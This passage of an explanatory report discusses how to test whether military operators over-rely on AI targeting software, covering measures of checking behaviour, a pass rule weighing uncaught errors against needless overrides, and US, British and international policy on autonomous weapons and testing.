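Records of what operators did before deciding can show why they missed an error. Suppose operators followed 40 wrong boxes. In 28 cases they never opened the thermal image, which would have shown that the engine was cold. In the other 12, they opened it and reported a launcher anyway. Putting the thermal image beside the box might prevent many of the 28 mistakes, but preventing the other 12 would require better training or less trust in the software.

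The table lists the main measures of this kind.

| Measure | Use in the drone test | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence opened | A log records zooming and switching to the thermal image | Operators may open an image without taking it in |
| Gaze | An eye tracker records whether they looked at the vehicle's load | Looking is not the same as noticing |
| Time to override | A clock runs from when the output appears to when the operator rejects it | A quick override may be a habit rather than a judgement |
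| Situation-awareness probe | The simulator freezes, the screen goes blank and the operator says where the vehicles were | Freezing interrupts the work and hints at what to remember |
| NASA Task Load Index | Afterwards, operators rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance | A low score may mean the interface is easy or that operators have stopped checking |

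Testers should split these measures by whether the software was right, just as they split the decisions. An operator who opens the thermal image for 30 per cent of both right and wrong boxes is checking more or less at random. An operator who opens it for 70 per cent of wrong boxes and 20 per cent of right ones is better at choosing what to check, and also opens fewer images overall if more than 80 per cent of the boxes are right.

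Testers also need to distinguish between operators opening the evidence and opening the software's explanation. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the underlying evidence more tended to report relying on the AI less, while people who used its explanations more tended to report relying on it more. If testers count both kinds of click together, they could conclude that operators were checking the software when they were being persuaded by it.

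An average response time can hide overrides that come too late. If operators take 14 seconds on average to reject a wrong box but a quarter of them take more than 20, the camera has moved on before those slower operators respond. Testers should count their late overrides as uncaught errors. In Benk and Miller's experiment, people took about 49 seconds per case when the AI offered evidence without a recommendation, and 29 seconds when it only made a recommendation. A design that protects judgement in an office could therefore be too slow for a drone feed.

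### Why trust questionnaires are not enough

Asking operators how much they trust the software is easy, and the questionnaires have some value. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes a 12-item Trust in Automation Scale and a three-item short form. Scores on both changed when researchers varied how trustworthy a system was, and scores on the short form also predicted whether people intended to rely on the system.

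However, intentions and ratings are only loosely related to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people's ratings of their own reliance correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed the AI, accounting for only about 18 per cent of the variation. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that earlier studies found no link between people's general tendency to trust and their reliance on AI. In interviews for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students expressed low trust in AI but relied on it heavily, partly because they found it socially easier to turn to than a human expert. An operator with 20 seconds per place could also rely on software they distrust because they have no time to do anything else.

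Trust seems to move the threshold, c, but a force mainly needs to know d′, so even a trust questionnaire that predicted behaviour perfectly would mostly measure the wrong thing. In the hotel-review experiment, people with more trust switched to right advice more often, but they also gave up right answers for wrong advice more often. The average trust score hardly differed between people with and without explanations (4.40 and 4.45 out of 7), even though the explanations changed what people did.

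It is better to ask operators how many of the next 100 boxes they expect to be wrong, because testers can compare the answer with the true rate. A large gap would show that training had given operators a false picture of the software. But Skitka's students showed that operators who give a realistic or even pessimistic answer may still not check.

### A pass rule

An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine, *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, argues that every high-risk use of AI needs a test of whether people can both exploit good advice and ignore or correct poor advice. For the drone, a rule that covers both could require an interface to meet four conditions:

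1. Operators follow no more than a set share of wrong boxes.
2. They overlook no more than a set share of launchers without boxes.
3. They needlessly override no more than a set share of correct outputs, with separate limits for boxed and unboxed places.
4. At the software's real error rate, the operator and software together do less harm than the software alone.

The force should set the limits before anyone sees the results, and compare them with the upper end of each confidence interval rather than with the observed rate. Otherwise a poor interface could pass by luck if the test included too few errors.

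The fourth condition requires a commander to decide how bad each mistake is. Suppose that rejecting a correct box means the drone has to make a second pass over the site, while following a wrong one may get a lorry driver killed. If 20 boxes out of 2,000 are wrong, the software alone leaves 20 errors uncaught. With A there are eight uncaught errors and 99 needless overrides, and with B there are four uncaught errors and 297 needless overrides. The table gives the total harm, counting each needless override as one unit.

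| Harm of an uncaught error | Software alone | With A | With B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 139 | 317 |
| 20 | 400 | 259 | 377 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 499 | 497 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 899 | 697 |

Interface A is worthwhile once an uncaught error is more than about 8 times as bad as a needless override, and interface B once it is more than about 19 times as bad. Both therefore fail at a ratio of 5. A is clearly better at 20, and B is clearly better at 100. If the second pass would come too late to stop a real launcher from firing, a needless override is far worse, which lowers the ratio.

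The first three conditions are also needed because the weights are partly guesses, and because many small successes can offset a disaster in a total. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes a similar problem in marking tests of AI use. Under its rules, good work elsewhere could make up for a single careless slip, but a leak of private information always kept the task below even the basic grade. The rules had been tried only on simulated candidates, but the principle suits targeting, where a force could set a much stricter limit for wrong boxes on ambulances than on abandoned vehicles.

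Testers can easily leave out the comparison with the software alone, because advice often makes people better than they were without it. Across the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, the AI was right in 77 per cent of cases. In 13 per cent of cases, the AI was wrong and the person had been right. People kept their answer in 80 per cent of these, gaining about ten percentage points over the AI alone. In another 21 per cent, the AI was right and the person had been wrong. People refused to switch in 66 per cent of these, losing about 14 points. On those averages, people with AI advice were right about 73 or 74 per cent of the time, so they would have failed the fourth condition if all errors were equally bad.

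Testers can also use the plain-video group to check whether dividing the work differently would improve results. Berger and colleagues calculated what would happen if a person and the AI judged each case separately and a second person settled any disagreement. In all ten datasets, this was more accurate than giving people advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, though it needed the second person in 22 to 49 per cent of cases. But when the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person sided against the AI only 47 per cent of the time, while people who received advice kept their right answer 80 per cent of the time. The more accurate arrangement could therefore exceed a strict limit on uncaught errors.

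## Testing requirements in military policy and law

*DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the Department of Defense's main rule on autonomous weapons, requires realistic tests and understandable interfaces but sets no limit on how many machine errors operators may let through. It binds the military services, the combatant commands and the department's other offices. It is an internal order, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress.

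### The directive's rules for interfaces and tests

The directive sets three requirements for a weapon's interface. It must be easy for trained operators to understand, for example by showing which actions they must perform and which the system will perform. It must also give transparent feedback on the system's status and have clear procedures for activating and deactivating the system's functions.

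These rules would exclude some bad designs. For example, a battery that switched from management by consent to management by exception without making the change obvious would break the first rule. But all three rules concern whether operators understand and control the machine, and an operator who does both can still accept its label when it wrongly identifies an airliner as "hostile".

| Requirement | Evidence that would meet it | Evidence it does not call for |
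|---|---|---|
| Understandable to trained operators | They can explain what will happen if they do nothing | How often they accept a wrong label |
| Transparent feedback on status | They notice when the radar or a data link fails | Whether they notice a mistake by software that is running normally |
| Clear procedures to activate and deactivate | They can turn off the automatic mode in a few seconds | Whether they recognise when to turn it off |

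The directive's testing rules are broader, requiring realistic developmental and operational testing of every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon, including against an enemy who adapts. One purpose is to minimise failures, and the glossary lists human error and faulty human-machine interaction among their causes. A tester could therefore argue that tests must check whether operators approve wrong labels. But the directive never mentions automation bias, and a service could run a realistic test in which the software made no mistakes. The directive also has an under secretary oversee minimum thresholds for "the performance of autonomy", which is not the same as the performance of the machine and operator together.

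After the first round of operational testing, the services must test software changes to make sure critical safety features still work, using automated tools whenever feasible. Such tools could replay thousands of recorded radar tracks overnight, but not show whether a more accurate version had led crews to check less.

### Which weapons need a demonstration

The directive comes closest to requiring evidence about operators in its rules for senior approval. Before the military fields certain autonomous weapons, two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must verify, among other things, that the interfaces, training and procedures have been "demonstrated" to let people apply the right amount of human judgment to the use of force. The directive doesn't specify what evidence would meet that standard, but a design document or a promise from the contractor shouldn't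 be enough.

Most of the systems in which an operator checks the machine's output do not need this approval.

| System | Directive's interface and testing rules | Senior officials verify the demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that searches for enemy bombers and attacks them by itself | Apply | Yes |
| Phalanx gun in automatic mode, defending a crewed ship | Apply | No |
| Wingman drone that fires only after a pilot approves | Apply | No |
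| Targeting software at a headquarters | Arguably do not apply | No |

The drone that hunts bombers needs the demonstration even though its operator has little to check after launch, while the wingman drone, which relies on a pilot to reject wrong targets, does not. This makes sense if a person's approval is a dependable safeguard. Experiments have repeatedly found that it may not be, and nobody has to show three senior officials that the pilot's approval is dependable in this particular cockpit.

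The services must certify that operators of all these weapons have been trained in each system's capabilities and in using it with appropriate judgment. But the certificate shows only that an operator completed a course. It would be better evidence of how operators check the system's output if passing the course required them to catch seeded errors without rejecting too much correct output.

For the weapons that need senior approval, the officials must also verify that someone is monitoring changes in the environment, the data and "use that could contribute to such failures". A crew that gradually stops opening tracks has changed how it uses the system, so a service could reasonably cite this rule as its authority to seed errors during routine work or to log what operators look at.

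### The overdue revision

The White House memorandum NSPM-11 allowed 90 days for updating the directive, ending on September 3, 2026. No revised version had appeared publicly by early December, so the January 2023 text was still the latest available.

Congress might know more than the public. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a 2023 law requires the secretary of defense to notify the defense committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain it. A later law requires a yearly report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. Unlike the directive, these are binding statutes, but they cover what the Pentagon approves and why, and neither seems to require results from tests with operators.

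The Pentagon has also disclosed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Without examples, outsiders cannot tell whether "demonstrated" has meant a long trial with trained crews or a few hours of testing with the contractor's staff.

Public information about NSPM-11 gives little reason to expect a rule on over-reliance. The memorandum requires testing AI systems for security and reliability, according to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. But people tend to stop checking machines that are reliable. Small Wars Journal (2026) lists another aim, that autonomous weapons should respect the chain of command and operational authorities. A weapon can meet this aim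 by firing only when an authorised officer approves, even if the officer checked very little before approving.

The Pentagon has described its policy similarly. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official states that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. The 2023 text requires appropriate levels of human judgment, but it does not require a human in the loop, and it sets out how officials can approve weapons that select and engage targets with no further human input. Even if every American weapon did have a human in the loop, that would not show that the human would catch its mistakes.

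### Targeting software and the gap in coverage

The directive generally doesn't cover stand-alone decision-support software, so it would require a service to test a missile's interface but not the interface of the headquarters software that chose the missile's target.

Just Security recommends that the revision address AI agents that plan and carry out several steps of an operation, and notes that in the Iran war AI was already automating or advising on steps before and after a weapon was fired. CSIS would go further and classify targeting software as a weapon system. If the Pentagon adopted a definition broad enough to include software that waits for approval, the existing rules on interfaces and realistic testing would apply without new ones.

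It would be hard to decide which systems a testing requirement should cover. The target database behind the Minab strike and the chatbot that misidentified the Chinese ship's cargo both contributed to serious errors, and neither looks much like a weapon. A rule based on how a program is used might be easier to apply. If officers can order a strike or a boarding based mainly on a program's output, the force should have to measure how often they accept that output when it is wrong.

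Other Pentagon rules fill part of the gap. In December 2024 the department issued a manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and it has a separate policy on human-systems integration, which means designing equipment around the people who will use it. Neither is limited to weapons, so a programme manager could already use them to justify testing targeting software with real analysts under time pressure, even though the directive doesn't require it. But such general guidance leaves much more to the manager's discretion than a fixed limit on uncaught errors would.

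### The office that oversees testing

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees standards for realistic testing, approves test plans for major programmes and judges whether weapons have met the standards. The services run most of the tests and want their own equipment to pass, so this office is mainly an independent check on them.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office cut to 46 government staff, about half its previous size. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's next budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. If the cost of examining each programme stayed the same, the office could examine only a third as many in the same depth.

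Tests of over-reliance would be tempting to drop because they take trained crews away from their duties for many hours, most of which pass without an error. Testing the software alone costs much less and produces an accuracy figure that can seem sufficient, although it does not measure over-reliance.

### The Senate's draft provisions

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the 2027 defence bill that would turn much of the directive into law. Liang reports that the bill would require weapons to allow human supervision and intervention, give their controllers adequate monitoring data, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. Those records would help investigators reconstruct what the machine did, but investigators would also need a record of what the operator opened, and when, to find out whether the operator checked it.

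The draft would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could be more useful for studying operators than the interface rules, because accident records leave out the errors that people catch. If crews had to report every wrong label they corrected, a service could begin to estimate what share of errors they were catching. That estimate would be too high, because it would still leave out unnoticed errors that did no harm.

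Another section would have the Pentagon assess how AI affects the retention of "essential warfighter skills". Bainbridge warned about this kind of skill loss in industrial plants.

The committee's text largely follows a separate bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The bill would keep the directive's requirement that officials verify a demonstration of the interface before fielding, and would extend it to "artificial intelligence capabilities" as well as autonomous weapons. This may not cover targeting software, because the bill exempts autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, the same phrase that creates the gap in the directive. But a lawyer could argue that software which only recommends targets is an AI capability and not an autonomous system, so the exemption doesn't apply.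 Congress could settle the question much more easily than a court or a programme office could.

The bill also defines human judgment oddly. It creates two "levels of human judgment" for weapons, but bases them on how much risk a failure would pose to human life. A high-risk weapon is at level 2, but the definition doesn't specify what its operator has to do. NOTUS makes a similar criticism of the Senate's defence bill, which forbids planning attacks without appropriate human judgment but doesn't describe what that judgment involves.

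The Coons-Reed bill would exempt a weapon without continuous human monitoring if the secretary of defense found it safer and more reliable for its intended use than verified alternatives with continuous supervision. The secretary would have to notify the defense committees, any of which could object within 30 days. This exception comes close to requiring the right comparison, because to make the finding honestly, the Pentagon would need to know how well the supervised system performed with its operators, including how many errors they caught and how many correct outputs they wrongly changed. The bill would not require this comparison before a force added a human supervisor.

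A verification would be valid for three years, but software can change many times in that period, and crews can stop checking within weeks. The bill would require monitoring in use and tests after changes to the system, but a crew's habits can get worse without any change to the software.

In its version, the House committee told the Pentagon to consider many of the same issues when updating the directive, but left more of the detail to the department. Congress had not settled the matter by early December. On December 8 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released what it called negotiated text, while Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* described versions from both chambers.

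In the December 8 text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), the research and testing title has sections on the test office's deputy directors, regional test hubs and an alternative testing pathway. None of its headings matches the Senate's framework for autonomous weapons. The framework may still be in the bill, because the Coons-Reed provisions deal with acquisition and could appear in another title. The bill won't bind the Pentagon until Congress passes it and the president signs it.

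### British and international texts

Britain's main policy, the Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), covers more kinds of software than the American directive. It applies to AI across defence and not just to weapons, so it covers a British targeting tool even if the tool is only software on a headquarters server. Like the American directive, it is an internal policy that the ministry can amend.

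More than 50 states have endorsed the 2023 *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, an American initiative. It calls on states to train people who use or approve military AI so that they understand its limits and can reduce the risk of automation bias. A separate measure calls for rigorous testing of the safety, security and effectiveness of military AI throughout its life.

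The declaration treats training and testing separately, which is a weakness because a state could teach its officers about automation bias and test its software thoroughly without ever testing the officers and software together. Such teaching did not reduce omission errors in Skitka's experiment, so a training course is poor evidence that operators will notice what the machine has missed. The declaration is also not legally binding, even on the states that endorsed it.

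A treaty could bind states, but negotiations have been slow. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2013, and a group of government experts was still discussing a draft text in 2025. The group's draft wording has touched on automation bias, but it is not binding. Just Security notes that the UN had hoped for a binding instrument by 2026 and attributes the shortfall partly to disagreement over definitions. Compliance with any duty to test operators would also be hard for outsiders to verify, since states rarely publish how their crews perform.

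### The dispute over speed

The Trump administration wants the military to field autonomous systems much faster. When Hegseth issued new guidance on counter-drone weapons in October 2026, a spokesperson for the counter-drone task force rejected "a slow-moving bureaucracy" as a way to meet a fast-changing threat (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). A corrected copy followed in November, and *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes the aim as reforming approval processes that have historically been long. The Pentagon also plans a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which is due to reach its first operational stage by October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

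The argument for this is serious. If drones are attacking a base now, troops may die while testers wait for a simulator. Rules also go out of date quickly. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a new AI policy could be outdated within six months. Developers might replace an interface before a year-long test of it is finished.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, made the opposite case in a letter to Hegseth a week after the memorandum, warning that a rushed revision could compress testing and lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths (Gallego, 2026). He also asked about mistaken recommendations from decision-support systems, not only about weapons. Another risk he raised was that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded system into killing an ally's civilians, hoping the ally would then close its bases or airspace to American forces. An interface that leads operators to trust the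 machine too much would make such a trick easier.

Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, is less worried. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys, though he thinks it would be useful for Congress to write the human role in decisions about force into law. His trust is probably justified for weapons that fail visibly, because commanders don't want missiles that miss their targets. Over-reliance is harder to notice because the system appears to work well until it makes a mistake.

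How much testing is worthwhile depends on how much harm the delay would do. Suppose a counter-drone system would save two lives a month, and a month-long test would catch 70 per cent of interface flaws serious enough to cause an accident that kills 50 people. Two lives would be lost during the delay, so the test is worthwhile if the chance that the system has such a flaw is above about 6 per cent. With a two-day test that caught only half of these flaws, the delay would lose about 0.13 lives, so the test would be worthwhile if the chance were above roughly 0.5 per cent. Even a force in a hurry should therefore usually run the short test, and it could run the longer one on recorded data after fielding.

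The operators' time need not cause much of the delay. In the comparison of two drone interfaces described earlier, 126 operators could each complete the long run of correct outputs and see five wrong flags in a little over eight hours. Finding 126 trained people, building the seeded footage and booking the simulators would take longer. A test office that kept the people, footage and simulators ready could test many systems quickly, so cutting the office is a poor way to speed up fielding.

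The directive lets the deputy secretary of defense waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. The waiver doesn't extend to the interface rules or to the requirement for realistic testing.

Untested interfaces fail in use, which is the usual reply to the speed argument, but testing is not enough by itself. Testing exposed one of Patriot's faults before 2003, but the Army did not act on the result. A test protects people only if someone has the authority to delay the system, change it or restrict its use when the results are bad. The 2023 directive gives senior officials that authority over a narrow group of autonomous weapons. For weapons that wait for an operator's approval, the decision generally stays with the organisation that wants to field them.
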